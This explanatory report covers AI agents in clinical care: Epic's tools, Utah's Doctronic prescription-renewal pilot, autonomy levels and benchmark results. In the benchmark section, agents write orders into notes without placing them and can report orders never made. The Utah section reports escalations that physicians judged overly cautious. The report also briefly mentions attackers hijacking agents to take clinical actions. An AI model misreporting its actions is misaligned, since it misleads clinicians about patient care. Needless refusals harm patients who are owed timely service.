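# AI agents in clinical care: autonomy, explainability, data exposure and human oversight

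## What is an AI agent, and what do such agents do in clinics today?

An AI agent in clinical care is a software system that works toward a goal over several steps and acts through other software, for instance by looking up laboratory results, preparing an order or messaging a patient. Most of these agents run on a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts the text likely to follow. Hospitals keep patients' histories, orders and messages in electronic health records (EHRs), so an agent with access to the EHR can reach much of the work involved in a patient's care, including notes, refill requests and test results that no one has followed up.

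Computers have advised doctors since the 1970s. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, traces this history from MYCIN, a program that recommended antimicrobial drugs using hand-written rules, through the image-recognition systems of the 2010s to today's language models. Software that reaches a diagnosis on its own isn't new either. In 2018 researchers published an evaluation of one such system, which detected diabetic eye disease in primary care. It answered a single question by following fixed steps, whereas an agent built on a language model chooses its steps as it works.

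### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that supplies a goal and a list of tools, which are functions in other software that the model may use. When the model outputs a tool call, a request in an agreed format for something such as a patient's last three potassium results, the wrapper program sends the request to the electronic health record (EHR) and adds the answer to the model's input. The model then produces another output, such as a second tool call or a revised plan. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the wrapper program stops it.

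Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, divide this loop into planning, action, reflection and memory. Planning splits the goal into steps, and action covers the tool calls. Reflection means checking the results for missing data or contradictions. Memory holds information from earlier steps of the same task or from a visit months ago. By November, Ardic no longer counted memory as essential. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) defines agents by planning, tool use and adjustment to intermediate results, and describes memory as helpful in some designs. Ardic also classes human oversight as a safeguard that people add, rather than a capability of the agent, so requiring a doctor's signature at the end may make a system safer but doesn't change whether it is an agent.

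Older tools stop after one step. A rule-based alert fires when a potassium result passes a set limit. A risk score turns a patient's data into a number, such as a 12% chance of readmission within 30 days. A simple chatbot answers a typed question. All of these are clinical decision support if a clinician reads the output, decides and acts. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) gives the example of a user asking for clinics. An older AI tool returns a list of contacts, while an agent retrieves the contacts, phones the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free slot.

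### An invented example: a potassium of 5.9

The patient and the agent in this example are invented; the medicine follows published guidance. A clinic sets up an agent to follow up outpatient blood tests. A potassium of 5.9 mmol/L comes back for a patient with heart failure who takes spironolactone and an ACE inhibitor. Doctors prescribe both drugs to protect the heart, and both tend to raise potassium, which at high levels can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The agent then works through these steps:

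1. It retrieves earlier potassium results and finds 4.8 three months ago.
2. It reads the medication list, the latest kidney function and the recent notes.
3. It looks up the clinic's guideline on high potassium.
4. It prepares an order for a repeat blood test within three days.
5. It prepares a medication change, a lower dose of spironolactone.
6. It drafts a message that tells the patient about the result, the repeat test and the new dose, and asks them to call if they feel unwell.

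Whether the last three items wait for a clinician's approval or take effect at once is the clinic's choice.

The UK Kidney Association's guideline *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults* (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) supports the repeat test. It classes a potassium level of 5.5 to 5.9 as mild and recommends a repeat within three days, or as soon as feasible, when such a result turns up unexpectedly outside hospital. Most of these patients can stay at home unless they are acutely unwell. But 5.9 is the top of the mild band, and at 6.0 the category becomes moderate and the recommended interval shortens to one day.

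The potassium reading alone doesn't determine what to do, either. For the same mildly raised reading, North Bristol NHS Trust's *Hyperkalaemia in primary care* advises repeating the test within 14 days if the patient is clinically well, repeating it within three days if the result is unexpected, and considering a hospital referral if the patient is unwell or has an acute kidney injury. An agent can find the patient's kidney function in the record, but it probably can't find out how the patient feels now unless somebody asks. The reading might also be false, since blood cells can leak potassium into the sample tube, and the UK Kidney Association's *Management of Hyperkalaemia in the Community* includes a step to rule that out.

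Changing the medication is the most debatable step. Reducing the spironolactone should lower the patient's potassium, but it would also reduce the protection the doctor prescribed it for. Another option for some patients whose potassium stays high is sodium zirconium cyclosilicate, a drug that binds potassium in the gut. In their July 2026 update, Alfonzo and colleagues lowered the threshold for it from 6.0 to 5.5 in people with heart failure or advanced kidney disease who are on less than the ideal dose of drugs such as ACE inhibitors. One raised result wouldn't qualify this patient, but if the repeat test confirmed it, an agent using the previous edition of the guideline would omit an option that a well-informed clinician would want to consider.

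Dinc and Ardic describe a hypothetical agent for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. It would track clotting tests, look for missed doses or new drugs that might explain a drift in the results, and alert staff according to urgency. A person would have to consent before any dose changed.

### What clinics use in late 2026

Much of the public information is about Epic, which has 43.7% of the US market for acute-care hospital records, and most of the numbers come from Epic itself. They measure adoption fairly well, but they are rather poor evidence of benefit.

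AI has become routine in clinical documentation. Fan and colleagues point out that ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are in use at scale. Epic's scribe runs in more than 70 specialties, and over 300 organisations use Epic's automatic summaries of patient records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). A scribe that only drafts a note is barely an agent. Epic's is much closer to being one because, according to the company's *Real results right now* (2026), it also queues up orders based on the conversation.

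Language models also draft replies to patients' messages. Fan and colleagues cite research finding that such drafts might reduce workload but occasionally contained content that could cause harm if left unedited. Since March 2026, some health systems have let patients ask health questions of Ask Emmie, an Epic assistant that answers in the context of their own records. Vendors such as Zocdoc and healow sell front-desk voice agents that book appointments, and healow's also sorts incoming calls.

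The closest real example to the potassium agent may be at The Christ Hospital in Ohio, where Epic's software finds incidental findings in radiology reports and manages the follow-up. Epic credits the software with an early detection rate of 69% for lung cancer, compared with a national average of 46%. Because this compares one hospital with a whole country, differences in screening or patient population could explain some or all of the gap.

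Other tools are still being piloted. Ergo Visit, an Epic product, compiles a patient's data and guides the clinician through an outpatient appointment. In August, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported that it had gone live first at Ochsner Health in Louisiana and that five physicians elsewhere were also trying it. Early adopters are using Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code, and Epic plans to release it widely in 2027. ECU Health has built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients, and Epic estimates that this saves 20 hours a week.

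The boldest pilot is in Utah, where Doctronic uses AI to renew licensed clinicians' prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, during which physicians reviewed the system's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, they asked for more information, but a second physician usually thought the request unnecessary. The AI handed the remaining 28% of cases to a person, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Unlike most research on agents, the pilot involves real patients. But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, the sample was small, and agreement between physicians and the AI is weaker evidence than good patient outcomes. Utah has started an independent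 review. The state's medical licensing board, which learned of the programme only after it went live, called in April for its immediate suspension.

Vendors are developing AI tools faster than some of their customers are adopting them. In October Epic launched Connectors, which lets its agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The company is also considering agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, however, has held back 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

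Most diagnostic agents that gather a history or choose tests are still prototypes. Fan and colleagues describe AMIE, a Google system that conducts diagnostic conversations by text. In a randomised, double-blind study, assessors rated it above primary care physicians on most aspects of the consultation, but the patients were actors. More than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians tested Polaris, a system for spoken conversations with patients, by playing the patients. A cancer-treatment agent that reads scans, pathology slides and the literature was evaluated on 20 realistic cases.

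### How little prospective testing there is

Xu, Ko and Kvedar graded the evidence behind clinical agents on a four-step scale. E0 means no peer-reviewed evaluation. E1 means early testing, by observation or simulation, with no measured effect on patient outcomes. E2 requires a prospective study in a real clinical workflow with a comparator. E3 requires a randomised or similarly strong study that demonstrates outcomes that matter to patients. Of the 29 systems in their table, 20 are at E0, 9 are at E1 and none are higher.

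The grading looks generous, because the evidence for three of the nine E1 systems comes from press or vendor material. The collection also mixes pharmacy robots and drug-discovery software with note-takers. The literature search ended in October 2025, before most of the launches described above.

Newer searches have found much the same kind of evidence. Fan and colleagues looked for studies up to 23 July 2026 and found that they still relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small panels of experts. Ardic's November review likewise found mostly technical validation, proofs of concept and conceptual work, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. The problem predates agents. Fan and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which only 5% used data from real patient care. This doesn't show that the tools now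 in clinics are unsafe, but it does mean that a hospital choosing an agent today has to rely largely on the vendor's figures and its own measurements.

### Disagreement over the word "agentic"

The amount of evidence depends partly on how "agent" is defined. Fan and colleagues include any goal-directed, multistep medical system with at least one mechanism such as planning, tool use or memory, and they found 557 studies. An earlier review that they discuss used a stricter definition and found seven. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, also use a broad definition, though they exclude static prediction and chatbots that answer a single question. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, from March 2026, criticizes authors for often using "AI agent" to describe predictive models, rule-based decision support and conversational interfaces.

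For patient safety, what the software can change without a person stepping in matters more than whether it is called an agent. A product marketed as an agent may only write summaries, while an ordinary refill tool may change the medication a patient takes the next day.

### Why acting raises the stakes

Three risks recur in the debate about clinical agents: mistakes, actions nobody can explain, and exposure of patients' data. Older software carries the same risks, but an agent's ability to act makes each of them worse.

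Xu, Ko and Kvedar point out that a transcription error in an older system produces a flawed note, whereas the same error in an agent's workflow can lead to a medication order before a clinician steps in. If the potassium agent read an outdated medication list and could only give advice, a doctor might notice the mistake. But an agent with permission to act would by then have changed a dose, booked a test and written to the patient. Because these actions all follow from the same wrong list, they are consistent with one another and look right to the next person who opens the record.

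Explanation becomes more pressing for a similar reason. A clinician can ignore a risk score that makes no sense to her, but once an agent has changed a dose, somebody has to establish which result, note and edition of the guideline led to the change. Xu, Ko and Kvedar expect this to be hard because exchanges between an agent's components add another layer to models that are already opaque.

A simple chatbot holds whatever people type into it. The potassium agent needs standing access to results, medication lists and notes, plus a channel for sending messages, and any of those connections can expose patient information. Xu, Ko and Kvedar also warn that attackers who break into an agent could use it to carry out clinical actions as well as steal records. The Connectors that Landi describes link agents to other companies' software, which gives hospitals more connections to secure.

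## How much may a clinical agent do on its own?

When people call a clinical agent's autonomy limited, they often mean that a hospital or a law requires a clinician to approve what the agent does. They may also mean that the agent can't do some tasks without help, even when it is allowed to try. In medical ethics, autonomy means the patient's right to decide about her own treatment and, more loosely, the clinician's freedom to use her own judgement, and an agent can limit both.

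These limits can vary independently. Software might be able to renew a blood-pressure prescription reliably but not be allowed to. A clinic might let an agent send orders even though it often gets them wrong. A doctor might also approve everything an agent does when the patients have never heard of it.

### Five levels of permission

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide permission into five levels:

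- A0, informational support: the software supplies information.
- A1, advisory decision support: it recommends something, and a clinician decides and acts.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: it prepares an action, which takes effect once a person approves it.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it acts within set limits, and nobody approves the individual case first.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management: it runs part of a patient's care and adapts as it goes.

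An autonomy level applies to one action in one workflow, not to a whole product. The same agent can operate at A0 for reading results and A3 for booking blood tests, so a hospital learns little from a vendor's claim that its agent is "autonomous" or "supervised".

Liu and Liu draw two boundaries on this scale. The action-enablement boundary lies between A1 and A2, where the software first prepares something executable, such as an order that needs only a click. At A2, usually called human in the loop, a person who has the relevant information must explicitly approve each action before it takes effect. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3, where case-by-case approval ends. At A3 there is at most a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and can step in.

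The steps of the potassium example fall on the scale as follows:

| Step | If a clinician approves each case | If the agent has standing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve earlier potassium results | A0 | A0 |
| Read medications, kidney function and notes | A0 | A0 |
| Look up the guideline | A0, or A1 once the agent recommends something for this patient | The same |
| Order a repeat blood test | A2 | A3 |
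| Lower the spironolactone dose | A2 | A3 |
| Message the patient | A2 | A3 |

At A1, if the agent's summary recommends a repeat test within three days, a clinician who agrees has to open the ordering screen and enter the test herself. At A2, the order is already waiting in her queue, and she approves it with one click. This saves time, but it also makes agreeing much easier than thinking the case through again.

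A3 covers a wide range of actions. A cautious clinic might let the agent book a repeat test on its own when the potassium is between 5.5 and 5.9 and kidney function is stable, and require it to escalate anything higher. Letting the agent lower the spironolactone dose would also be A3, though it is a much bigger step. An agent at A4 might manage the patient's potassium for months, adjusting doses and test intervals as results came in.

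An action's autonomy level alone is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Liu and Liu address potential harm separately, through a safety case that ties each permission to evidence and remaining risks. They regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some actions. Their article is a viewpoint, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same action to the same level.

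### The gap between marketing and practice

In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States about how much agents really do alone. The interviewees develop medical AI, bring it into hospitals or use it with patients. The video interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers chose some interviewees directly and found others by referral, then coded 577 pages of transcripts for recurring themes.

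Definitions of "agentic" varied among the interviewees, much as they do in the literature. Developers mentioned planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to the clinic tended to mean software that automates a workflow in concrete steps. A start-up's chief executive described a spectrum from passive listening tools to conversational ones. An ethics and policy fellow wouldn't call most current products agentic. A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword" and complained that people in the field keep moving their promises to next year's systems.

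They agreed much more about how much an agent should be allowed to do on its own. Nearly all said current systems need continuing human oversight, and one clinical AI researcher described the systems as "0% autonomous". Even the successful tools work under oversight. One assistant for programming deep brain stimulators cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician reviews the settings before they take effect, which is A2. Vendors still market agents as capable of clinical reasoning on their own.

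Limited ability also holds agents back. The professor described asking a system several times which clinical trials a patient could join, and getting sometimes four and sometimes none. Another interviewee gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and a lot of forms. An agent that only fills in the forms does a small part of that job. Interviewees also mentioned liability, which would limit how much even a very accurate agent could do on its own.

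Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous AI doesn't exist in clinical settings. That is too strong as a general statement, given the software for diabetic eye disease that researchers evaluated in 2018, but it seems a fair description of language-model agents at the end of 2025. Most of the study's interviewees build or study AI, and the participant list includes only two clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. Still, the interviewees would probably have heard of an agent practising alone. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also write that autonomy in deployment is decreasing, but a single round of interviews can't show a trend.

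### Utah's prescription pilot

In January, a month after the last interviews, the Utah Department of Commerce announced an apparent counterexample. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described Utah as the first state to evaluate "autonomous AI" for renewing prescriptions. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

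The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once.

A patient who wants a renewal first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name matches and searches Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, for a more recent prescription. She then answers questions about what the drug is for, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new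 drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

The eligible drugs include spironolactone and the ACE inhibitor lisinopril, so the patient in the potassium example could use the service. Suppose she asked for more spironolactone before anyone had followed up her potassium result of 5.9. The workflow in the agreement covers monitoring tests as part of the medical history but has no step for retrieving results from a hospital's records, and she could easily know that she had a blood test without knowing what it found.

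The state has recognised the problem. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists stronger record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

Under the agreement, physician review shrinks in three phases:

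- Phase One covers the first 250 patients. A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase Two covers the next 1,000. A physician still reviews every renewal, but afterwards.
- Phase Three has no fixed end. Reviewers check 5–10% of renewals each month.

On Liu and Liu's scale, Phase One is A2, and Phases Two and Three are both A3. The biggest change therefore comes at the start of Phase Two, when physicians still review every case but a patient can collect the drug before that review. Reaching 250 patients isn't enough to start Phase Two. Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

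Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One, so a physician was approving every renewal from a service that the state had announced as autonomous. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe this gap between announced and actual autonomy, and their finding of near-total oversight held at least until then. But Utah now has a signed agreement that includes a route to A3.

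#### What the first results show

The 91% agreement rate from the first five months rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either the first or a second physician accepted it. The higher figure slightly overstates agreement because the second physician reviewed cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the extra review could raise the rate but not lower it.

If the remaining 3% carried over into Phase Three, about 30 of every 1,000 renewals would be ones that two physicians had doubts about. A 5–10% sample would catch two or three of them, after the prescriptions had gone out. Many of these might be harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between its software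 and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counted 192 eligible drugs in March, while Fierce Healthcare later counted 191, possibly because the state has since removed one from the list.

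#### What the critics object to

Most of the criticism concerns what happens after Phase One. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent its letter in April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good defense of Phase One, but it doesn't defend the later phases.

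The American College of Physicians (ACP) opposes renewing prescriptions without a physician's review at the time. It points out that a refill request can lead a doctor to notice a worsening condition or a drug complication. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, adds that laboratory work may be overdue or a new medicine may interact with the old one. The ACP also argues that agreement rates alone can't establish that the software is safe to use independently. This seems right, because agreement shows that the software decides as the reviewers do, but both can miss a raised potassium level if they rely on the same incomplete history.

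The software used in the later phases may also differ from the version physicians checked. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, now that physicians have found some of its escalations overly cautious. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns that vendors may be able to change an accepted tool significantly without facing as much scrutiny as they did originally. Tuning would be fairly harmless if the state sent the new version back through Phase One, but much riskier if the state counted the old version's results towards Phase Two.

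Utah is widening the experiment. In October it added pilots for first prescriptions of acne treatments, for refills and for pelvic floor care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have also signed contracts to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Starting a drug is a different decision from continuing one that a clinician has already chosen, so good results on renewals would be weak evidence for the acne pilot.

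### Clinicians' and patients' freedom to decide

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. After a short briefing on agentic AI, each participant talked for 30 to 45 minutes about how it might affect their work. The participants volunteered and were mostly predicting, so the study is better evidence of what clinicians expect than of how agents actually affect them.

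They were fairly open to handing over scheduling, documentation and coordination, but more worried about clinical tasks that involve risk or judgement. Many expected to save time on routine work and then spend some of it checking the agent. One nurse said the work "just shifts", and Mache and colleagues call this second-order workload.

The participants also expected to stay responsible for whatever the agent did. Physicians talked about answering for bad outcomes, and nurses about having to notice and correct wrong actions at the bedside. Clinicians using such an agent would lose some control over their patients' care but keep all of the responsibility for it. One nurse was happy for a system to coordinate the next steps but wanted to know what it had done and changed.

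Utah's agreement handles responsibility differently. A provider who works for Doctronic can be the named prescriber on a renewal without interacting with the patient and, from Phase Two on, may not have made the decision to renew. The state will not take professional disciplinary action against the provider for relying on the AI in that role, but injured patients keep their legal remedies.

The main protection for patients is consent. Before the software discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient who runs the service, that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge these disclosures before continuing, and she can ask for a physician's review at any point.

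These terms are decent, but the required disclosures don't include whether a physician will check the renewal before it goes out. That is probably what many patients would most want to know, and the answer changes between phases. Consent also means less when the alternative is a long wait for an appointment. The state's slides for the medical board list patient data use and consent among the risks people raised during consultations.

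Agents inside hospitals raise a harder problem, because the patient never signed up to use one. In the potassium example, she had a blood test and might first hear of the agent in a message announcing a lower dose. She may have her own view on whether a safer potassium level is worth less protection for her heart. Holding the agent at A2 doesn't solve this, because a clinician's approval doesn't mean the patient has agreed.

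Asking patients about every background step would be impractical, and few would want to approve the retrieval of an old blood test. A clinic could instead tell patients in advance that an agent works on their records, and ask them before the agent changes a treatment.

### Should agents get more permission?

The best argument for A3 is that software at A2 still needs a physician's approval, so it can collect the history faster but can't serve more patients than physicians have time to review. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic notes that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that some have no providers at all. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. When a prescription runs out, the pharmacist often has to chase the prescriber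 while the patient waits.

Delay can harm patients. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These are a vendor's figures, and the difficulties include cost, which automatic renewal doesn't remove.

Supporters can also argue that critics compare the software with an ideal renewal. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If the usual alternative is a quick click at the end of the day, a system that asks about side effects and interactions every time might well be safer. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight always put patients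 at risk. The supporters' argument is a strong point against his position, because a physician's click isn't necessarily much oversight.

One reason to stay at A2 is that nobody has yet shown the benefit. In its three-month update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock availability and support in several languages. It plans to measure most outcomes in later phases. This schedule protects patients while the safety data come in, but Utah may give up case-by-case approval before it knows whether the service helps anyone. The state could start by measuring gaps in patients' medication during Phase One, though 250 patients may be too few to show much.

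There are also ways to reduce delays without an agent. Doctronic's own proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how annual prescription refills can save physicians two hours a day. But longer prescriptions give doctors fewer chances to notice a problem, which is also the main objection to automatic renewals.

Much of the disagreement is about how often a physician's review catches something the software would miss. Utah's results are only weak evidence on this, because the first and second physicians to review a renewal often disagreed about whether it needed more information. Following those patients would show which physician was right more often.

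How much the agent may do on its own probably also depends on the action. An unnecessary potassium test means a needle stick and some lost time for the patient, whereas a late one could leave a dangerous level untreated, so the repeat test is a good candidate for A3. Lowering the spironolactone exchanges one risk for another in a patient the agent can't examine, so waiting for approval from a clinician and the patient seems worth the delay.

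## How often do clinical agents get things wrong, and how do their errors spread?

How often an agent makes mistakes partly determines whether a clinic should let it book a repeat potassium test by itself. There are few figures from real patients, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. The best models of 2026 complete nearly all the short record-keeping tasks in these benchmarks, but fewer than half of the long ones.

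### How researchers test an agent

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated hospital record system. The system holds about 785,000 de-identified entries from the records of 100 Stanford patients and uses FHIR, a data standard that most commercial record systems support. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks, such as finding a patient's latest magnesium level, recording a blood pressure or ordering a referral. The agent has nine tools, including ones for searching laboratory results and creating medication orders, and must finish each task within eight rounds.

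In one type of task, the agent has to check a patient's latest potassium reading and, if it is below a threshold, order 10 milliequivalents of replacement for every 0.1 of shortfall. If the threshold is 3.5 and the reading is 3.2, the agent should order 30 milliequivalents, with the right patient and drug code on the order.

A grading program then scores the attempt. It compares answers to questions with reference answers and checks the contents of orders against rules. Jiang and colleagues' software accepted any readable order and reported success without carrying it out, so the record never changed.

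*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) starts each attempt with a fresh copy of the patient's record. The agent enters its orders in that copy, and a script then searches it for the expected drug, dose and frequency. Checking the final record matters because an agent can report an order that it never placed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best of the 12 models on MedAgentBench in 2025, completed 70% of the tasks. It completed all of the one-step tasks, 82% of the two-step tasks and 23% of those with three or more steps. It completed 85% of the tasks that involved looking things up and 54% of those that required a change to the record.

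Some of the failures in that benchmark were formatting errors that had little to do with medicine. A model that answered "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" failed because the grader accepted only the number, and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced wrongly formatted actions in 54% of cases. The early scores therefore probably understate the models' medical knowledge. They are a fairer measure of the models as agents, since a real record system would also reject a malformed order.

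### What 2026 models score

MedAgentBench has become too easy for the strongest models. A second version, described in *Medmarks* (2026), gives the agent calculation tools and a memory that gains a new instruction after each failure. *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from both versions and 15 other sources to test agents that read screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard, as a clinician would. GPT-6.1 Terra completed all of the roughly 30 tasks sampled from the first version and 87% of a similar sample from the second.

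PhysicianBench is much harder. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and they take 27 tool calls on average. In one, the patient has a drug-resistant urinary infection and is about to start chemotherapy. The agent has to assess kidney function, choose an antibiotic and document that it is safe. Liu and colleagues divide the tasks into 670 checkpoints, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all its checkpoints.

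*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the consultation itself. Clinicians wrote 333 cases, and a second language model plays the patient. The agent has 32 turns to take the history, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must get the diagnosis right, ask about every topic the clinicians marked as essential, use every required tool and stay within the limits on its actions.

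| Benchmark | How the agent works | Model | Tasks fully completed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Tool calls | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 70% | Jiang and colleagues |
| MedAgentBench | Screen, mouse and keyboard | GPT-6.1 Terra | 100% of about 30 | Qiao and colleagues |
| PhysicianBench | Tool calls | GPT-5.5 | 46% | Liu and colleagues |
| PhysicianBench | Screen, mouse and keyboard | GPT-6.1 Terra | 10% of 10 | Qiao and colleagues |
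| KlinikeBench | Conversation and tool calls | Claude Opus 5 | 29% | Fang and colleagues |
| KlinikeBench | Conversation and tool calls | GPT-6 Astra | 24% | Fang and colleagues |

GPT-6.1 Terra's 10% on PhysicianBench is one solved task out of ten, which is weak evidence of the model's ability. It also isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 46%, because the way an agent reaches the record affects its results. Qiao and colleagues tested another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 601 tasks, both with tool calls over a direct data connection and by having it click through the ordinary screens. It solved 173 tasks only with tool calls and 81 only through the screens. A hospital therefore can't assume that an agent tested with tool calls will do as well through the screens.

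On KlinikeBench, Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 91% of the cases correctly but passed only 29% overall. It covered 90% of the essential topics, but it used all the required tools in only 44% of cases. A typical case has four essential topics and five required tools, and one omission fails the whole case even if it would not have harmed the patient. Without scores for doctors working under the same rules, it's hard to say how bad 29% is. But the gap between its diagnostic accuracy and its pass rate does show that correct diagnoses, which get most of the attention, are a poor guide to whether an agent did the work behind them.

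Liu and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the agents' failed checkpoints were in clinical reasoning, 19% in carrying out actions, 18% in documentation and 12% in retrieving data. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left something out, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

When these two models failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the order in the note without placing it. In the potassium example, the note would mention a repeat test within three days, but the laboratory would have no request for one. The next clinician to read the note would probably assume somebody had booked the test.

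### The cancer agent and its 20 cases

Ferber and colleagues (2025) described a cancer-treatment agent in *Nature Cancer* that reads scans and pathology slides. It connects GPT-4 to image-analysis models, a database of cancer mutations and literature search. On 20 realistic cases, the agent's decision-making accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 without the tools. It chose and used suitable tools 87.5% of the time and cited the relevant guidelines correctly 75.5% of the time.

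An improvement from 30% to 87% is too large to dismiss as luck, even with 20 cases, and is good evidence that tools help a model with this kind of work. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so neither number is much of a guide to how a current model would do, with or without tools.

Twenty cases are also far too few to measure rare, dangerous mistakes. If an agent makes such a mistake in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 14% and *n* is 20, that chance is about 5%, so an agent that made no dangerous mistakes in 20 cases could still plausibly make them in one case out of seven. By the same calculation, GPT-6.1 Terra's perfect score on about 30 tasks is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

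### Why small errors add up

If errors at each step are independent, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete about 82% of ten-step tasks without error (0.98¹⁰). Over 27 steps, the average number of tool calls in PhysicianBench, the error-free rate would fall to 58%. To complete 95% of ten-step tasks without error, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

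An agent can do quite well at every stage and still fail most of its tasks. PhysicianBench has between six and seven checkpoints per task, so working backwards from GPT-5.5's 46% success rate would give a pass rate of about 89% at each checkpoint.

Real steps usually aren't independent, because some patients are harder than others. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients are simple and the agent never errs on them, while the other 20% are complicated and it gets each step right 90% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%. It completes 87% of ten-step tasks correctly, compared with 82% if the steps were independent, but only 35% of those for complicated patients.

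If an agent completes a task in ten steps that each succeed 98% of the time, its overall success rate can range from 80%, if no two errors ever fall in the same task, to 98%, if they always fall together. Independent errors give a rate of about 82%, which is close to the worst case. When errors cluster, fewer tasks fail, but the patients whose tasks do fail are worse off because each is subject to several mistakes.

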